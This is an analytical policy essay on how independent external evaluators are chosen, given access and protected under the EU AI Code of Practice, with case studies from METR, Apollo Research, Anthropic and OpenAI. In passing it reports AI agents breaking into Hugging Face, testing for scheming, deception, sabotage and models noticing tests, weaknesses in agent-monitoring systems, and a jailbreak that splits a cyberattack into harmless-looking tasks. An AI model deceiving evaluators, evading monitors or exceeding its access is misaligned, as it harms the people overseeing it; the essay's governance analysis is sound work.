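The firm testing for cyberattacks gets the model to take over a practice network in 6 of 20 attempts, while the developer's own team had managed 2 of 20. The developer's Framework requires additional safeguards if the model succeeds more than 5 times, so the developer restricts advanced security work to vetted customers, assesses the risk again and keeps its release date. The Code doesn't make clear whether the outside firm must also test the new restriction. The developer could instead have argued that the firm's network was unrealistically weak and released the model unchanged, provided it still judged the risk acceptable and explained its reasoning.

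If the search for a loss-of-control evaluator fails, the developer can still release the model on 7 April. Suppose two organisations apply, but one is a university group that can't secure its computers, and the other is a start-up that withdraws because the developer wants to approve anything the start-up publishes. The developer treats the missing test as a source of uncertainty and limits how long the model can work without human approval. In the Model Report, it describes its call for evaluators and explains why it appointed neither applicant. The explanation is weakest for the start-up, which withdrew because of the developer's own terms.

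Measure 7.4 is better read as requiring the developer to justify leaving any risk without outside testing, because the duty in Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately. Read literally, the measure might not require the explanation in this case. It requires a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved", and one did test for cyberattacks.

The procedure takes about twelve weeks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that leading developers release a model about every two months on average. A developer on that schedule would have to start searching for evaluators before it had a model to test, or sign long-term contracts with a few of them. Such contracts would save time, but they would give the same evaluators a steady income from one developer.

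### The case for letting developers choose

The most obvious argument for letting developers choose their evaluators is that few people can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that many experts own shares in AI companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few. Kalkar and colleagues found that the standards and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet, so an outside body would have little basis for choosing an evaluator. A developer's research staff, by contrast, often know who is good.

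An outside body, instead of the developer, could choose evaluators from the same pool and ask the developer for advice. Customers are scarce too, since the chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models. Losing even one client would therefore hurt an evaluator, which is a reason to worry about who chooses the evaluators.

Security is a more serious argument. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI developers. A company bears much of the loss if its evaluator is careless, so it has a good claim to choose the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on a developer's premises may see secrets unrelated to their task. They recommend supervision, vetting and a waiting period before an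 evaluator can work for a competitor.

Those precautions work regardless of who appoints the evaluator. Banks and nuclear power plants also protect dangerous or valuable things, yet they admit government inspectors they did not choose. A developer's security concerns justify letting it reject an evaluator with poor security, but not letting it choose among the secure ones.

Developers can also appoint evaluators faster than a public body could. An allocation committee that collected bids for every new model would hardly keep up with a release every two months, but a committee could instead assign a group of evaluators to each developer for a year or two. The contracts and background checks would then be complete before the next model was ready.

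The developer knows its model best. If it has trained a model to run laboratory equipment, it can look for an evaluator who understands both laboratories and AI. But it can also use that knowledge to identify evaluators who are likely to miss a problem. The developer could instead give an outside body a technical description of the model and let that body choose the evaluator.

### The case for outside assignment

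Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient when companies can shop around for one. Their main precedent is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings and later lost much of their value.

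The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect. Those agencies also relied on bad assumptions about house prices, which agencies with no ties to the banks might have shared. An evaluator under the Code doesn't give a model a grade, and a developer that used two evaluators must attach both reports if they are available. This requirement makes it harder to hide a bad result but doesn't stop the developer from choosing the firm whose methods usually find the fewest problems.

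An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors under the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were much more truthful, and their factories then polluted less.

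The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone contributed. The economists could also check a reading by measuring again, whereas nobody has an equally reliable figure for how much a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Without such a figure, random checks are less useful for AI evaluations. It is also easier for an evaluator to favor a client without anyone noticing, so the choice of evaluator may matter even more.

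*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors may believe future work or continued access depends on the result even when their fee doesn't, and it calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying them. Concern for reputation can deter leniency only if outsiders can find out which evaluators were lenient, which is difficult when contracts are confidential and reports may stay unpublished. This weakens the usual reply that evaluators depend on their reputations because a firm known for missing dangers would soon be worthless to its clients.

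Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a committee would assign evaluators according to their expertise, past performance and conflicts of interest. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for each completed stage of the work, whatever they found. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund.

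Such a fund would need legislation, as Kalkar and colleagues recognise, and a voluntary code can't impose a compulsory fee. It would also need competent people to make the assignments. The AI Office might be the natural choice, but in July 2025 the chapter's chairs were already calling for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff to handle its existing work.

Most of the arguments for developer choice support giving the developer a say in the appointment but not the final decision. According to Kalkar and colleagues, either Britain's Financial Conduct Authority or the regulated firm can appoint the expert for a special review, and the firm pays in both cases. The AI Office could have a similar power to appoint evaluators for releases that worried it, while developers continued to appoint them for the rest.

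Even when audits are compulsory, the company often chooses the auditor. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Soder and Oueslati cite as a model for AI, requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, and the platforms select their own auditors. However, the Act bars auditors who have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. The Code could adopt all three limits and still let developers choose their evaluators.

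## Evaluators given access after a model is released

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer must monitor a systemic-risk model while it is on the market and give outside evaluators free access to it. Evaluators apply under criteria that the developer publishes. The developer may not retaliate against them and can delay publication of their findings only for a limited time. The Code doesn't offer these two protections for testing before release.

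### What evaluators can test

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues lists eleven ways to monitor a model after release, such as bug bounties, public leaderboards and checking known malware for signs of the model's use. Developers only have to take these into account. Access for evaluators is a separate and firmer duty. For each systemic risk, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

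- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to that risk;
- that version's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, with its chains of thought if available.

Ordinary customers usually can't get a model's full reasoning or its least-safeguarded version. Many developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, but the full text may show that the model noticed it was being tested. Evaluators have a stronger claim to the least-safeguarded version after release, because before release the Code requires access to it only "as appropriate". They have a weaker claim to study the model's internal activity, which Measure 3.5 doesn't mention.

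Measure 3.5 exempts only models that count as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. A developer whose search for evaluators fails can skip outside testing before release, but Measure 3.5 makes no exception for a failed search. If nobody suitable applied, the developer would probably have to relax its criteria or seek out evaluators, because the measure requires an adequate number of them and zero is unlikely to count as adequate.

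"Free" means the developer can't charge for access. The measure does not require the developer to pay evaluators or provide the engineering support they get before release. Evaluators therefore have no fee to lose, but the role mainly suits people with other funding, such as university researchers and grant-funded non-profits.

### What the developer decides

The developer writes the selection criteria, which must be "suitable". It can set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security measures for each kind of access. For example, it could give forty groups access to the public version and its reasoning, but give only three, all with secure offices, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. That would be reasonable, because a criminal could do a lot of harm with a stolen login to a model that rarely refuses requests.

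Published criteria at least let a rejected applicant compare the decision with the rules, but the Code does not require the developer to give reasons, decide by a deadline, hear appeals or name the evaluators it admits. A developer could use a criterion such as "a record of responsible research" to turn away a persistent critic. The Model Report might not show this, because the developer has to explain its choice of evaluators there only for testing before release. The AI Office could still ask about the decision, since Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and provide them on request.

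The EU's Digital Services Act handles a similar problem differently. Researchers who want internal data from a very large online platform to study its systemic risks apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. The platform can ask for changes to a request, for instance on security grounds, but it doesn't select the researchers. Nothing in the Code prevents developers from letting an outside body screen applications in the same way.

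The AI Office may eventually give developers a common standard for their criteria. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at its July workshop. The workshop focused on evaluators that developers engage, so it is unclear whether the scores would also apply to researchers who seek access after release.

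The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so developers must judge how many evaluators and how much access are enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a classification of access types, find that even "appropriate" access has no clear practical meaning in the Code. They also report that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. After release, a cap of a few hundred queries a day might be enough to confirm a known weakness but not to search for new ones.

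The developer also chooses the form of access. It can offer an online interface, invite evaluators to its premises, lend them hardware or let everyone download the model's parameters. On-site access is safer for testing the version with the fewest safeguards, but it favors evaluators who can travel and spend weeks away from their own tools.

A public download gives evaluators the most independence because the developer can't select who tests the model, watch the tests or withdraw access afterwards. However, running a large model takes expensive computers, which a small research group may not be able to afford.

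Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for access to begin. If a developer takes four months to process applications and releases a new model every two months, evaluators will start work on a model that most customers have already stopped using.

### Protection from retaliation

AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers may need to do. The company could respond by closing the tester's account or threatening to sue. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish people who test their models in good faith.

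Measure 3.5 contains a promise of this kind. A developer may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that they:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly permitted it;
2. do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, collect only what they need, don't spread it and delete it once the law allows;
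3. do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
4. do not threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain with what they have found;
5. follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

An evaluator who accidentally crashes the service therefore keeps the protection. The third condition matters most to people who test dangerous abilities. It should be acceptable for them to have the model write a working cyberattack and try it on a practice network, but not on a real hospital. Under the fourth, announcing a publication date isn't a threat if the evaluator is following a disclosure policy agreed in advance.

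The ban doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation. A developer could end a research grant, or leave an outspoken evaluator out of its next round of paid testing, and argue that neither step was legal or technical. This is a serious gap for organisations that test models both before and after release. They may feel the pressure described in *Frontier AI Auditing* to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their future access.

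It is also unclear whether the ban protects a researcher who does not get free access and tests the public version through a paid account. The text refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the developer has given free access. On that reading, a developer that rejects an applicant also denies them the protection. A broader reading, covering anyone who meets the Code's definition of independence, would better serve the aim of finding risks.

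If a developer accuses an evaluator of breaking a condition, the Code appoints no one to settle the dispute. The evaluator could complain to the AI Office, but a voluntary code doesn't obviously give evaluators the right to sue. Evaluators would be safer if the developer repeated its promise under the Code in their access agreement.

### The limit on delaying publication

The fifth condition also restricts the developer, which must state in its disclosure procedure that it cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. This is short by the standards of software security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

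Suppose a university group tests the model from the earlier example, which went on sale on 7 April 2027 with advanced security work restricted to vetted customers. The group finds that anyone can get around the restriction by splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks. It tells the developer on Monday 7 June. Ignoring public holidays, the developer can delay publication until 19 July and use the time to improve the restriction. If it then closed the group's account for publishing the finding, it would break its commitment under the Code.

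The Code allows a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. It sets no maximum length for this delay, and the developer is the first to decide whether the exception applies. The most alarming findings are the most likely to qualify. If an evaluator discovers prompts that make a model explain how to produce a pathogen, most people would want the prompts withheld until the developer has fixed the problem.

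But the evaluator could usually publish the conclusion without the prompts. Customers and regulators would then know that the safeguards had failed, and criminals would learn little about how to defeat them. The exception is best read as covering only the dangerous details, since delaying the whole report would rarely be "necessary".

A developer that hasn't published a disclosure procedure shouldn't be able to rely on the fifth condition, because evaluators can't follow a procedure that doesn't exist. The Code doesn't state this explicitly, but any other reading would let a developer avoid the ban on retaliation by failing to publish a procedure.

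### What the developer can do with the results

After release, a developer may access, store and analyse evaluators' results only to assess and reduce the model's systemic risk. It may not train its models on the inputs or outputs of their tests without express permission.

This is weaker than the rule before release, under which the developer needs permission even to store or analyse the inputs and outputs. A practical reason for the difference is that developers monitor live services for abuse, and an evaluator's requests for malware look much like a criminal's. But the weaker rule may also let a developer watch a test as it happens and fix the particular weakness before the evaluator publishes. Users benefit from the fix, though a narrow one could make a general problem look solved.

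The ban on training may not cover separate filters. The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so read literally, the ban doesn't stop a developer from training a filter on an evaluator's prompts. The filter would block those prompts and perhaps close variations. The evaluator's test would then be a poor measure of whether the safeguards work against attacks the developer hasn't seen.

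A serious finding can also oblige the developer to update its Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment, which may require outside evaluators appointed under the pre-release rules. The developer is the first to judge whether a finding is serious enough, but a finding is harder to dismiss once it has been published.

### Why the difference from pre-release testing matters

The main differences that affect independence are these:

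| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer appoints evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office | Evaluators apply under published criteria; the developer doesn't have to explain its choices |
| Test data | The developer can't store or analyse it without permission | The developer can analyse results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but can't train its models on the data without permission |
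| Retaliation | No express ban | A ban on legal and technical retaliation, with five conditions |
| Publication | Evaluators control it, subject to confidentiality agreements; no deadline | The developer can normally delay it for at most 30 business days |

The protections are strongest for the evaluators who are least likely to need them. A university group with its own grant and no contract can publish a damaging report at little risk to itself. An evaluator brought in before release has neither protection and may depend on the developer for income, early access and, if its contract is strict, permission to publish.

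Confidentiality explains part of the difference. An evaluator who published 30 business days after reporting a problem might reveal a product that the developer hadn't announced. But the Code could have counted the 30 business days from the release date, which would have kept the product secret without letting the developer suppress the findings. It is harder to see why the ban on retaliation should apply only after release. Developers need to be able to act against an evaluator who leaks secrets, but a condition in the ban could have allowed for that.

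Measure 8.3, on risk culture, offers a partial substitute. It lists several signs of a healthy culture, including that a developer doesn't retaliate "in any form" against people who learn about systemic risks through work for the developer and inform the authorities. Those people could include a hired evaluator who goes to the AI Office, and "any form" is broad enough to cover a cancelled contract. However, non-retaliation is only an example of good practice here, and the measure doesn't clearly protect an evaluator who informs the public.

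The AI Office is now considering publication rights for one group of evaluators who may work with unreleased models. In November 2026, the European Commission invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include on what grounds, and for how long, a developer might delay or redact these evaluators' reports, and whether the reports should indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Those details would also be useful when a developer relies on the exception in Measure 3.5.

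### What developers had published by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published selection criteria specifically for Measure 3.5 or announced a programme under it. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because a company could put its criteria on a little-noticed help page. The European Commission's page about the Code lists the signatories but doesn't link to any criteria.

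A developer's safety policy would be a natural place for its evaluator selection criteria. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's transparency law. The Code requires such a framework to describe planned monitoring in general terms, but developers must publish the selection criteria even if they don't publish the framework.

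Some developers gave researchers free credits before the Code. These may help with the first kind of access, but credits for the public version don't satisfy the duty to provide the version with the fewest safeguards. A programme under Measure 3.5 would also need to include the Code's limits on retaliation and delay.

The AI Office may know more than the public does. According to Mondaq, its first requests for information also covered monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests.

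The Signatory Taskforce is a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how developers can assess systemic risk by analysing how their models are used after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that this information can complement tests done before release. The summary doesn't mention access for outside evaluators.

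A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), goes further, arguing that developers who test only once no longer meet the Commission's expectations. But the Code already required continuous monitoring, so the meeting probably clarified an existing duty more than it created a new one.

Usage analysis can reveal things an evaluator would miss, such as thousands of customers using a model for the same kind of fraud. But it can't replace independent testing, because the developer holds the data and does the analysis.

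Participants in the meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern whether a developer may advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A developer that relies on one has an interest in calling its rival's model dangerous, so evaluators with access to both models would be a better source for that claim.

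## How developers have used outside evaluators since 2025

The largest developers were already using outside testers when the Code appeared in July 2025. Since then a small group of organisations has tested one model after another, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside their companies. Developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so the public learns about these arrangements mainly from system cards (the reports published with new models), company surveys and the evaluators' own publications.

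### Testing before release

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents. Its *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in September. METR published its own summary of each. Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with unfinished versions.

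Both evaluators specialise in the risk of humans losing control of AI, so the Code also required OpenAI and Anthropic to have evaluators for the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, unless an exemption applied.

The Future of Life Institute compared four models from 2025, partly by surveying the companies, so more detailed terms are available for them. The time given for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

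| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Grok 4 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, Microsoft, and UK and US government institutes | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Unnamed companies and civil-society groups | Unnamed |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception, sabotage and others | Deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and societal risks | Not stated |
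| Time | Two to three weeks at most | Less than a week | Three to five weeks at most | More than five weeks at most |
| Version tested | Included one without trained refusals or filters | Early version | Preview version with filters off | Included one without trained refusals or filters |
| Publication | After OpenAI's review, but free for later tests of the released model | After Anthropic's review | Google's staff wrote the reports | After xAI's review |

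The Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Only xAI clearly gave a tester that long, though Google may have. It would be unfair to call all the shorter tests breaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the Code, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties on model developers began. Anthropic's testers had the least time, although Anthropic had somewhat longer to adjust because it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025.

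Some of METR's deepest work is unrelated to any particular release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' full written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Meta took part although it has refused to sign the Code, so signing is a poor guide to how much a developer will show outsiders.

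### Whether these testers were independent

The UK AI Security Institute fits the Code's definition most easily, because the British government funds it and no developer controls it. Microsoft, which tested GPT-5 for several kinds of harm, is harder to classify because it is a major investor in OpenAI and has built many of its products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can't give Microsoft orders, and Microsoft doesn't need fees from OpenAI. But a finding that delayed GPT-5 would also have delayed Microsoft's products, which looks like operational dependence. OpenAI had eight other testers, so it mattered little whether Microsoft counted as independent.

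Google pays its outside testers for their time. The Code allows this, but because the testers are not publicly named, nobody outside Google and the AI Office can find out whether a tester gets most of its income from Google. The testers chose their own methods and gave Google their data and analyses, but Google's experts then rated how serious the results were. This is a bigger concern than the payments, because an evaluator's freedom to reach its own conclusions protects very little if the developer's staff make the important judgments.

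OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards include about the results, but it lets evaluators check the summaries for factual errors. METR published its full report on GPT-5, which readers can compare with OpenAI's summary.

### How much access is appropriate

Before release, evaluators get deeper access only "as appropriate", which the Code's glossary explains by referring to best practice, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

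| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can query the model and read its answers; minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| 2 | Can also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word; substantial information | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| 3 | Can examine all the internals and retrain the model; comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative processes |

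The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can see the company's own test results may notice what the company forgot to test. More time also reduces false alarms, because the evaluator can repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

Charnock and colleagues take seriously two objections to giving evaluators deeper access. It could leak secrets, since word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator with several clients might carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be overworked. They suggest interfaces that show some of a model's internals without handing over the model, accounts that expire automatically, secure rooms for documents, and a staff member to coordinate the evaluation. These measures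 answer the security objection well but are less convincing on staff time, because somebody has to build and run them.

Level 1 would have a small role under the Code, because the exemption for similarly safe or safer models will often cover minor updates. The proposal suggests level 2 or 3 for a flagship model. The GPT-5 testers could query a version without safeguards but apparently could not inspect its internals, so their access to the model was closer to level 1.

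In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tried a way to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite while hiding AVERI's questions from Google and keeping the model secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how they put the encrypted questions and the encrypted model into a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them.

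The method stops a developer from training its model on an evaluator's questions. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The model had already been on sale for a year, so this was a trial of the method, not a pre-release evaluation.

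Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model may be a mistake, because a tendency to deceive could appear halfway through training and further training could then teach the model to hide it. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. It expects this to be easier to schedule than testing before release, because the work can run alongside training without causing delays.

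### Money and free credits

In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

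METR therefore has no fee to lose, but developers give it what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations and its own research. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for much of its use of public models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

AVERI's policy is similar. It takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

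AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's list of supporters includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. The Code's definition doesn't mention a developer's investors, so this link would not disqualify METR unless the AI Office reads "associates" broadly.

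METR's published work gives little sign of favoritism toward Anthropic or its investors. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section argued that the danger from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

METR also has a small contract to advise the AI Office on loss-of-control risks. If the Office ever has to decide whether METR is independent of a developer, it will be judging its own adviser, though the contract gives METR no reason to be lenient with developers.

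Evaluators disagree about whether to refuse payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in older industries. This position is reasonable because few organisations can raise as much from donors as METR, and a field that depended entirely on donations could shrink quickly if a few donors lost interest.

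Paid evaluators can at least disclose their clients. Epoch AI, a research group that builds AI benchmarks, lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside its consultations for the AI Office. The list doesn't show what share of its income each client provides, which a regulator would need to know to judge financial dependence.

### Anthropic brings evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access the same day. Over the summer, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face.

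Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers.

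Accenture's size helps it meet the Code's definition of independence. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add about $200 million a year to revenue of roughly $70 billion, so losing the contract would barely affect Accenture's finances. But Accenture has a separate business interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

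On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with stricter criteria. AFP reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies like Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition. The Code's definition does not include it, so a large consultancy can be more acceptable under it than a small specialist with a single client, even if the consultancy makes far more money from selling the developer's products.

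Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out the company's own standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity requirement goes further than the Code, which has no express rule on shares.

In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. METR planned to pay for the work itself.

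Publication was a difficult subject in the negotiations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open and settled on three tiers:

- At the first tier, evaluators do narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing part of a risk report on these terms.
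- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- At the third, which only METR has reached, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR's six evaluators work separately from colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This protects secrets but prevents the six from asking those colleagues to check sensitive evidence.

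METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than an evaluator silently leaving things out. Readers who can't see the evidence still have to trust METR's judgement, so it matters more that METR has no reason to favor Anthropic.

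### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns.

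Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

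OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found problems that the employees' public letter did not mention. It agreed with the letter's recommendations on working with outsiders and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. METR declined to comment.

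The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the information it says the employees mishandled, and the employees have an interest in disputing the charge. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trustworthy evaluator.

The dispute still matters for evaluators' independence because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look. If OpenAI's employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR, they will say less, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Neither the Code's ban on retaliation nor its examples of a healthy risk culture clearly cover an employee who answers an outside evaluator's questions.

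OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, although Balesni had feared it would use them as an excuse to end the relationship. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI then chose METR for its next programme.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

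OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by earning rewards) and plans another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

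METR will have more access than it did in the summer, when its investigators had six days at OpenAI and the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. It can now sample intermediate versions of a model from the training run and study the model's training records, which is close to what Apollo asked for in July.

Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

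The rule on employee conversations is reasonable, since an engineer may be wrong or repeating a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI some control over which evidence Apollo can use, especially evidence that exists only in people's memories. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore important.

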